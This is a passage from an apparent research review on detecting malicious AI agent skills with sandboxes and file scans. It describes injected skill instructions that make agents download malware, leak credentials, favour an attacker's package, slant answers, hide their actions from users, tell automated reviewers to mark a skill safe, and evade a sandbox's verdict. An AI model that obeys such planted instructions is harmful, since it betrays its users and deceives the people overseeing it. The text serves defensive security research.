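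Without a description of the attack to check against, the judge would have to know what a fair answer looks like. Bad answers are easy to recognize if the agent introduces itself as someone else, but hard if it recommends a slightly worse laptop for plausible reasons. A tester could ask for the same comparison several times with and without the skill, and check whether the ranking changes. But a skill is supposed to change the agent's answers, so someone would still have to decide whether the change serves the advertised task.

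For these payloads, reading the skill's files has an advantage over running the skill, because they contain the biased instruction. Some scanners miss most skills with biased or false content, but a good file scan may be the main way to find the attack rather than just a first filter.

Such attacks seem rare so far. Only 12 of the 703 wild skills in MalSkillBench had one of the six behaviours aimed at the agent's reasoning. The true share could be higher, because Guo and colleagues started their search from published reports of malicious skills, and users are less likely to notice and report a biased answer than a stolen password.

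SkillDetonate's recall on skills found in the wild doesn't measure how well it detects these attacks. Ji and colleagues included only skills whose harm showed up in system calls, which excluded any skill that merely slanted the agent's advice.

### Injected instructions that do leave system calls

A sandbox can observe many prompt injections because they make the agent do something on the computer, as all nine of the behaviours in this group do. An agent told to upload a file, for example, has to open the file and contact a server, just as a malicious script would. SkillDetonate caught nearly all the undisguised attacks in SkillJect, which work through injected instructions, so sandboxes can detect these injections well when the agent complies.

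MalSkillBench can't confirm that result, because its verifier judges prompt injections from the agent's text even when they should produce system calls. An agent can write that it sent a file without having done so. The verifier confirmed 88% of the injections aimed at the computer and 72% of those aimed at the agent's reasoning. Checking the system calls for the injections aimed at the computer would show how many of those attacks really happened.

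Attacks on the agent's reasoning sometimes leave traces too. One skill found in the wild tells the agent to stop explaining itself and act only by running commands. The user sees less of what the agent is doing, but a system-call recorder still logs every command. Another skill describes the agent as an independent being and contains a script that rewrites the agent's prompt. The skill aims to collect other agents' prompts and spread to those agents. If the script saves the new prompt, the sandbox can record that a file changed, but someone would still have to read the file to see that the change was malicious.

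### Recommending an attacker's package

An agent can also do harm by giving advice that the user follows after the test. Programmers build software from packages, ready-made code that they download from public registries. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register one of those names and wait for someone to install it. *Trust Me, Import This* describes a way to cause such recommendations on purpose. In this attack, called dependency steering, a malicious skill makes the agent favour the attacker's chosen package in ordinary programming tasks.

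The researchers measured the share of programming requests for which the agent's code or installation commands included the chosen package. They used an automated search to find changes to a skill that raised this share. On their default set of requests, the share ranged from 35% with the least susceptible of five open models to 100% with the most susceptible. They mostly optimised the skills for effect and switched off the part of the search that rewards stealth, so these rates are closer to the maximum an attacker could achieve than to what a carefully hidden attack would achieve.

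A test run may show only that the agent wrote a program that names an unfamiliar package. The attack can succeed later even if the agent doesn't install the package during the test. If the agent does install it, the attacker can keep the package harmless until the skill has been approved, then publish a malicious version.

The commercial sandbox SandyClaw nevertheless classified the skills made for all five models as malicious. Two of three static scanners found nothing, and the third reported a low risk. Only one of four tools that use language models or agents flagged the skills.

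The researchers then adapted the attack by revising a skill based on the reasons SandyClaw gave for its verdict. When they tested the new version, SandyClaw's verdict dropped from "malicious" to "suspicious", and its report on the skill's behaviour during the run changed to benign. The revised skill still steered the agent for 65.52% of requests, down from 89.66%.

This is one of the few published tests in which an attacker adapts to a sandbox, but it is small. It involved one model and one package, and the percentages are consistent with 19 and 26 out of 29 requests. A cautious marketplace could still have held back a skill rated "suspicious". SandyClaw also includes a language model, and the original detection may have depended more on that model's judgement of the skill than on anything the skill did. The study didn't follow the attack through to a compromised computer or test closed commercial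 models as the programming agent.

A tester could check for dependency steering directly by giving the agent ordinary programming tasks with and without the skill and comparing the packages it chooses. A package that appears only with the skill, and is new or missing from the registry, deserves a closer look. Reading the skill may also help. The attack still worked when the researchers lightly disguised the package name in the skill, but it failed when they removed or heavily obscured the name. The attacker therefore has to leave the name in a form the agent can recover, and a scanner with a good model might recover it too.

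### Skills that do harm only together

Testers usually run one skill at a time, and Zhu and colleagues built attacks that exploit this. One attack uses three skills for reviewing prescriptions. The first plays down a drug that the patient recently stopped taking, the second lowers the severity of any interaction involving that drug, and the third leaves low-priority alerts out of the summary. Each change has a plausible medical reason, but together they keep the doctor from seeing a severe warning.

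Zhu and colleagues call this a skill cascading attack and define it by three conditions:

- Each altered skill passes a scan on its own.
- Together, the skills cause harm in response to a realistic request.
- Restoring any one of them to its original form removes the harm.

The researchers altered real skills from ClawHub to create 213 such cases, averaging just over three skills each. The attacks worked 89.4% of the time across three agents and eight models. Because the researchers kept only cases that had already worked once, this rate shows that working attacks carry over well to other agents, but not how often a new attempt would succeed. When they restored one skill in the three-skill cases, success fell to between 13% and 18%, so the third condition holds for most cases but not all.

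*CoRedSkill* (2026) reports a similar pattern for attacks spread over three skills. The attacks never worked with one malicious skill installed, worked 36.6% of the time with two, and always worked with three. With two, the agent sometimes filled in the missing step itself. A sandbox that tested each skill alone would have recorded no attack.

Installing all the skills together would solve only part of the problem. Zhu and colleagues consider seven attack goals. Four concern what the user reads, such as a missing warning or a slanted recommendation, and leave no revealing system calls. A recorder has a better chance of catching the other three, which are sending out private data, acting on files the user didn't mention and taking actions the user didn't request. In tests of four tools that monitor an agent during use, the attacks got past each tool at least 82% of the time. These tools differ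 from the sandbox detectors described earlier, but they also look mainly for ordinary security violations.

The attacker has to get several skills onto the same computer. Zhu and colleagues say this is feasible because users often install a whole set from one developer, though they don't know how often it would happen. Skills can also cause harm together without anyone planning it. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) describes how one skill's favourable safety assessment can lead the agent to accept a risky action that another skill proposes, even though neither contains an explicit attack instruction.

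*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) argues for checking the whole set of installed skills together. If one skill can read private files and another can contact outside servers, each may be acceptable alone, but an agent with both can leak a file. This is sensible advice for a user or a company, but a marketplace can't test every combination. A marketplace with 65,000 skills has about 2.1 billion possible pairs, which would take one copy of SkillDetonate more than 10,000 years to test. Someone adding a skill to 20 installed ones has only 20 new pairs to test, which would take about 51 minutes. The 190 new groups of three would take another eight hours.

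File analysis can narrow down the combinations to test. *ColluSkill* (2026) describes ChainGuard, a tool that scans a new skill together with those already installed. Zhu and colleagues tried a scanner that summarises each skill, works out what the skills could do together, and generates a scenario in which the result would be harmful. When each skill in an attack relied on the one before it, as in the prescription example, the share of attacks that passed fell by more than 30 percentage points. The scanner helped less when the skills contributed separate pieces to the final answer, but it could still help choose which groups of skills to run in a sandbox.

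### Harm in a later session

An attack can also be split across two tasks. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) presents 270 test cases in which one skill leads the agent to write malicious content into a file during one task, and another skill leads it to use that file in a later task. The cases cover 30 work scenarios, three attack patterns, and three places to put the malicious content in the first skill.

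Deleting the sandbox after each run, which is otherwise good practice, ends the test before the second half can begin. A tester could instead save a copy of the environment after the first task, start a new session from it and give the agent a related task. This would also reveal payloads that wait for the next session to start, like the one in project-init. If an attack needs a second skill, the tester would have to install that skill too, and would first need a reason to suspect the pair.

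## What marketplaces and products in use show

Marketplaces mostly check skills by reading them, although most of the malware researchers have found there would leave a clear trace in a test run. A few companies sell test runs but have published little evidence of how well they work. A test run can also miss a skill that behaves harmlessly during the test and turns malicious a week later.

### Malware on ClawHub

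In early 2026, the security company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, or about 12%. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* (2026) describes ClawHavoc, a campaign that placed more than 300 malicious skills on one marketplace. The skills' instructions listed downloading and running a program as a routine setup step, and the program stole browser passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, a single ClawHub account published more than 300 infected skills, with names like "Yahoo Finance" and "Google Workspace".

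Attackers have kept using the method. In November 2026, the security company Acronis reported more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills that posed as utilities and delivered trojans, cryptocurrency miners and password stealers (Help Net Security, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*, 2026).

The 703 wild skills collected by Guo and colleagues came from 50 ClawHub accounts, but two accounts published 569 of them (81%). In 607 skills (86.3%), the malware was a fake prerequisite. One of these skills, google-workspace, lists a program called openclaw-agent as a requirement. It links to a password-protected archive on GitHub and provides the password, with instructions to run the program inside. The password probably helps the attacker, because a scanner that doesn't use it can't see the archive's contents. About a third of the 703 skills targeted people who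 own cryptocurrency.

The collection grew from public reports to other skills by the same authors, so it over-represents large campaigns.

### Which of these a test run would expose

The table covers the main behaviours in the collection and what a sandbox could record of each.

| Behaviour | Skills | What a test run could record |
|---|---|---|
| Malware delivery | 609 | The download and the attempt to start the program |
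| Credential theft | 33 | The opening of a decoy key and the connection that follows |
| Data theft | 18 | The files opened and the server contacted |
| Privilege escalation | 15 | The command that asks for extra rights |
| Remote code execution | 7 | The download and the commands it starts |
| Attacks on the agent's goals, identity or rules | 12 | Often only the agent's answer, sometimes a changed file |

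The first five rows add up to 682 skills, so system calls could in principle expose 97% of the collection. The 12 skills in the last row (1.7%) are harder to expose, although project-init, which changes Claude Code's settings, is among the easier of these.

The sandbox may run a different operating system from the one the malware targets. The skills that Acronis found deliver malware for Windows and macOS, while the published sandboxes run Linux, where those programs can't start. The trace would still show the download and the failed start. SkillDetonate should flag the skill on that evidence because it forbids downloading programs from untrusted sources, but SkillSentry may not, because it counts only completed effects.

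A tester could send the downloaded program to a second sandbox with the right operating system. VirusTotal's *Process trees in Livehunt* (2026) describes how the service already runs ordinary programs in several sandboxes and records which process started which. In October 2026, VirusTotal added a sandbox for recent Macs. In one test in that sandbox, a password stealer that only 6 of 76 antivirus engines recognised showed a fake password prompt, copied the user's stored passwords and uploaded them. It also downloaded a second program. When VirusTotal ran the second program alone, the program stopped in under a second because it needed files left by the first. A skill tester should therefore also send the second sandbox everything the skill wrote, since the downloaded program may do nothing by itself.

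Some fake prerequisites also rely on the user to install them. An agent may repeat the request and wait, but the sandbox has no user to comply. The tester then needs software that simulates the user, or has to treat the request itself as evidence.

### Confirming malicious skills by running them

*Do Not Mention This to the User* describes the survey of 98,380 skills mentioned earlier, which used sandbox runs to confirm attacks. In January 2026, the researchers collected the skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP, two sites that index skills on GitHub, and narrowed them down in three steps:

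1. Rules searched the scripts and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, and a language model looked for manipulative instructions. This left 4,287 skills.
2. The researchers ran these skills in Docker containers that held fake API keys and login keys. They tried each skill three to five times with different inputs, under a 60-second limit, and recorded system calls, network traffic and file access. Suspicious behaviour appeared in 762 skills.
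3. Two researchers separately examined the recordings and code of all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

The sites have since removed all 157 reported skills. The removals support the verdicts, though a site has little reason to keep a skill that researchers have reported. One publisher used a single template to make 85 of the skills, all of which imitated well-known brands.

A recording can add evidence about several of the confirmed skills. A skill called math-calculator opens a connection that gives the attacker a command line on the user's computer. Another, Plan Refine, sends all of the agent's requests to Claude through the attacker's server, where the attacker can read every prompt and document. A trace would show the agent contacting an unfamiliar server instead of its model provider. A detector that exempts only the provider's own addresses would catch this, but one that ignores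 all traffic from the agent's main process would not.

Other skills were built to act maliciously only under certain conditions. Stealth Ops downloads its second payload only if it has administrator rights, the computer's name suggests a live business system, and the time is outside working hours. Two more wait for a codeword. An ordinary test run is unlikely to meet these conditions.

The study reports a precision of 99.6% for the whole process, but the test was easy. Its 150 malicious skills came from the 157 the process had already confirmed. The 150 benign skills had matched none of the suspicious patterns, so the test excluded the credential managers and similar tools that had caused most of the false alarms.

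### How many the sandbox missed

The researchers also read 413 of the 4,130 candidates that the process had not confirmed. They classified 93.2% as dormant malware that the test had not triggered and 1.9% as attacks that need more than one session. The remaining 4.9% were legitimate security tools. If the same shares held for all 4,130, the process would have missed about 3,900 malicious skills and confirmed 157, a recall of roughly 4%.

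That estimate is hard to accept as it stands. The 4,130 include the 605 skills that the sandbox flagged and the reviewers then dismissed, mostly as benign tools. Those tools alone should make up more than 7% of the sample, but the reviewers found fewer than 5%. The estimate also implies that about 4% of all the skills are malicious, while Zhao and colleagues confirmed 1% on ClawHub. And reading in the code that a skill would do something under a certain condition is weaker evidence than seeing it happen.

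The test was still probably too limited to catch most attacks. Sixty seconds is less than the median time that Bühler and colleagues measured for ordinary tasks, even with their fastest model. The researchers also recorded outgoing traffic without letting it reach its destination, which protected other people's servers but also stopped skills from downloading their payloads. ESET found skills whose harm appeared two or more stages after the skill ran. Some "debugging helper" skills, for instance, downloaded scripts that led to a cryptocurrency miner being installed and login keys being stolen. A sandbox that blocks outgoing traffic would record only the first request in such a chain.

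### VirusTotal's analysis of 35,878 skills

VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) describes a larger set of malicious skills, identified by file analysis. VirusTotal classified 6,637 of the 35,878 skills submitted to the service as malicious, and 62% of those contain no malicious code because their payload is a plain-language instruction.

A system that reads files flagged the 6,637 skills. The analysis describes no test runs, so nobody has confirmed that all of these skills do harm. The total also doesn't imply that 18% of marketplace skills are malicious, because skills that people submit to a malware service may be more suspicious than average.

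The finding about instructions is consistent with the survey of 98,380 skills, where 84% of the harmful elements in confirmed malicious skills were in SKILL.md. Many of these elements tell the agent to download a program or upload a file, so a sandbox could still record those actions.

In 90 of the malicious skills, the author had also hidden the instruction from human readers. In 56 of them it follows a long run of blank lines, in 28 it is inside a comment that web pages don't display, and in 6 it uses invisible characters. Three examples show how much the result of a test run would depend on the payload:

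- A checklist for reviewing code contains a hidden command to download and run a script. If the agent obeys, the trace shows both steps.
- A skill for writing sales emails tells the agent to send a hidden copy of each message, with the user's research spreadsheet, to an outside address. The tester would need to provide a fake email account to see this.
- A skill that looks up World Health Organization data tells the agent always to report zero malaria in Nigeria. The system calls would look normal, and the tester would have to compare the answer with the real figure.

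Another skill contains a note to automated reviewers, claiming that it has passed an audit and telling them to mark it safe.

### What marketplaces check before publication

After the first campaigns, ClawHub began sending every published skill to VirusTotal. According to The Decoder, ClawHub approves skills whose scan result is harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It also rescans all active skills daily.

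One part of this check is Code Insight, which VirusTotal (2026) extended to OpenClaw skills in February. It uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash model to analyse SKILL.md and the scripts it refers to, and to summarise what the skill does, such as downloading programs or reading sensitive data. The model infers this behaviour from the files, although VirusTotal presents it as what the skill really does. ClawHub's own reviews work in a similar way. Its scan report on a browser-automation skill, *AIR SDK* (2026), describes a review of the skill's files, metadata and installation instructions.

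Daily scans are useful because antivirus companies keep adding newly discovered malware to their lists, so a skill that passed on Monday may fail on Friday. They don't help when the harmful content is on a website outside the package. Malicious skills have continued to appear. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, reported new ones in June, including two that steal data from Macs.

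As of December 2026, no public marketplace appears to require a test run before it publishes a skill. The nearest known equivalent is private. The security company Permiso says a Fortune 500 customer sends every skill in its internal registry through SandyClaw, Permiso's commercial sandbox.

### Products that run skills

Permiso's *Introducing SandyClaw* describes a process much like that of the research sandboxes. The customer uploads a skill, chooses a language model and writes a test prompt. SandyClaw then runs the skill with a live agent, records the run, and checks the recording with four rule-based detection tools and Permiso's own rules. The customer receives a verdict and the full record it is based on. An agent can also submit a skill for testing before installing it.

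Supplying the full record is useful because a reviewer can check whether a suspicious upload went to the service the skill was meant to use. But Permiso also claims that nothing the skill does goes unobserved, which seems unlikely given the many gaps in the individual recorders. The announcement gives no recall or false-positive rate. The only published attack on SandyClaw, the small dependency-steering experiment, reduced its verdict from "malicious" to "suspicious".

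The result also depends on the customer's choice of prompt and model. Chen and colleagues found large differences between combinations of agent and model, although Permiso says the choice of agent framework doesn't change the analysis. Customers can also save time by looking up earlier verdicts in a shared database, but an old verdict may rest on a different prompt or an earlier version of the skill.

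Zenity, another security company, introduced a similar product called AI Total in August 2026. It also runs each skill with a live agent in a sandbox, using fake credentials and sensitive-looking files as bait, and compares the skill's behavior with its stated purpose. This description also comes from the vendor. Independent researchers could learn a good deal by running both products on the same new skills, including benign ones.

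### A skill that changed after its review

In June 2026, the security firm AIR reported an experiment that shows why a clean result can become out of date. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to build web pages with Google's design tool Stitch. AIR got the skill into a popular GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars and advertised it on Instagram.

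The skill told the agent to install Stitch's software by following the documentation at stitch-design.ai. AIR owned that address, which at first led to Google's genuine documentation. Every scanner that AIR tried rated the skill safe. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but a criminal's script could have taken files.

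One of the scans, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), is still public. Dated 23 April, it lists the link, the important clue, among its findings, but describes the installation as standard and wrongly describes the site as the vendor's own.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* points out that nobody has confirmed this number and that AIR was about to launch its own marketplace of checked skills. The method doesn't depend on the number. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) traced the skill through public GitHub records and described the attack as still live in September.

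A test run during the review would probably also have produced a clean trace, because the agent would have opened the link, read the genuine documentation and installed the real software. The same test after the change would have recorded an unknown script and an outgoing message, even though the skill's text was the same. A very strict sandbox might have flagged the first run because the agent was taking installation instructions from an unlisted address. But many legitimate skills link to outside documentation, so that rule would cause frequent false alarms.

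Criminals have used delayed changes too. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign that Zenity found on skills.sh. The attackers copied existing skills under similar names, kept the copies harmless until they had many downloads, and then added instructions to steal login keys, passwords and other credentials. One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installations, though one user can account for several. The registry's owner, Vercel, removed the skills it was told about, but this didn't delete them from users' computers.

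### Pinning versions and checking again

Version pinning keeps a skill at the exact version that passed the test until someone approves a new one. It would have protected users who installed the copied skills while they were harmless, because the malicious update would not have reached them. It would not have stopped AIR's attack, where only the linked page changed. To prevent that, an organisation would also have to store its own copy of the documentation and fix the version of any software the skill installs. Pinning also delays security fixes.

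The alternative is to repeat the test. Suppose that a tester reruns a skill every T days, that the attacker changes the linked page at a random time, and that each later test has a probability r of detecting the change. On average, the next test comes half an interval after the change, and each miss adds another full interval. The average time before detection is therefore:

T × (1/r − 1/2)

At SkillDetonate's 87% recall, weekly tests would leave the malicious page undetected for an average of 4.5 days, and daily tests for about 16 hours. These figures are optimistic because they depend on the repeated tests being independent. An attacker who controls the page can also show the genuine documentation to visitors from a known testing service and the malicious version to everyone else.

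A tester could run fewer tests by recording every page the agent opened during the first test, checking those pages each day, and rerunning the skill only when one changes. Many pages change for innocent reasons, so the tester would still run a fair number of unnecessary tests. The tester would also miss any page the agent didn't open the first time.

### Monitoring during use

Since a harmful change can take effect between two tests, users also need protection while the skill is running. In June, VirusTotal (2026) described a tool that offers this for OpenClaw and another agent, Hermes. It automatically submits unfamiliar compiled programs for analysis, but never scripts or text. If VirusTotal is unavailable, the agent continues by default. Users can turn on blocking, but only for files that exactly match known malware.

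These choices protect privacy and keep the agent working. The tool should help against fake prerequisites that deliver known malware, but it would do much less against AIR's script or an instruction to send emails to a stranger.

New malware is also a problem for it. AIR reported a campaign called TrojanPony in November 2026, according to IT之家's *速查：专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷*. The attackers copied popular skills, kept their useful functions and added a password stealer for Windows. By 26 November, AIR had found 487 affected code repositories, including 413 surviving copies of the malicious skills. One skill was still listed on skills.sh with three passed audits. Nobody had submitted its malicious files to VirusTotal, so a tool that blocks only known files would have let them run.

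Confinement restricts malware whether or not anyone has detected it. If the operating system lets the agent contact only a few approved servers, neither a new password stealer nor AIR's script can contact any others. A company could draw up the list of approved servers from the test run's trace, after checking that the skill needs each one.

### Testing every new skill

The computing needed to test new skills is modest. Guo and colleagues cite a rise in daily submissions on major platforms from under 50 to over 500 within weeks. At SkillDetonate's average of 153 seconds per skill, 500 submissions take:

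500 × 153 seconds = 76,500 seconds, or about 21 machine-hours

One copy of the sandbox could just keep up with submissions. Running each skill ten times, or receiving ten times as many submissions, would require about nine copies. Retesting every skill weekly on a marketplace the size of ClawHub would require about 17.

False alarms are a bigger difficulty, and their effect depends on the share of skills that are malicious. The table estimates the alarms from 10,000 skills, based on SkillDetonate's 87% recall on wild skills and 2% false-positive rate on benchmark skills. The 1% share is an assumption, but the others come from published counts, including the security company Snyk's count of 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 ClawHub skills, cited by Guo and colleagues.

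| Share of skills that are malicious | Basis | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 14 | 200 | 6.5% |
| 1% | Assumption | 87 | 198 | 31% |
| 1.9% | Snyk | 166 | 196 | 46% |
| 12% | Koi Security | 1,038 | 176 | 85% |

The published shares differ so much partly because the researchers studied different sites at different times and required different evidence. Koi Security's count includes a large campaign on a young marketplace, while the lowest figure includes only skills that researchers had confirmed after a short test. Most of a sandbox's alerts could therefore be correct during a large attack, but false once the marketplace has removed the obvious malware.

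If 500 skills were submitted a day and 1% were malicious, SkillDetonate would raise about four true alarms and ten false ones a day. If we also assume that a reviewer needs half an hour for each alarm, reviewing them would take about seven hours a day, roughly one full-time job. The sandbox would still miss about 240 malicious skills a year.

Repeating each test would catch some of those but could also add false alarms. If a marketplace flagged any skill that failed at least one of ten runs, and false alarms occurred independently in each run, the false-positive rate would rise from 2% to 18%, or from ten false alarms a day to about 90. The real increase would probably be smaller, because a skill that logs in to an unlisted service will tend to cause the same false alarm in every run. A marketplace could also save the reviewer's decision and request another only when the skill does something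 new.
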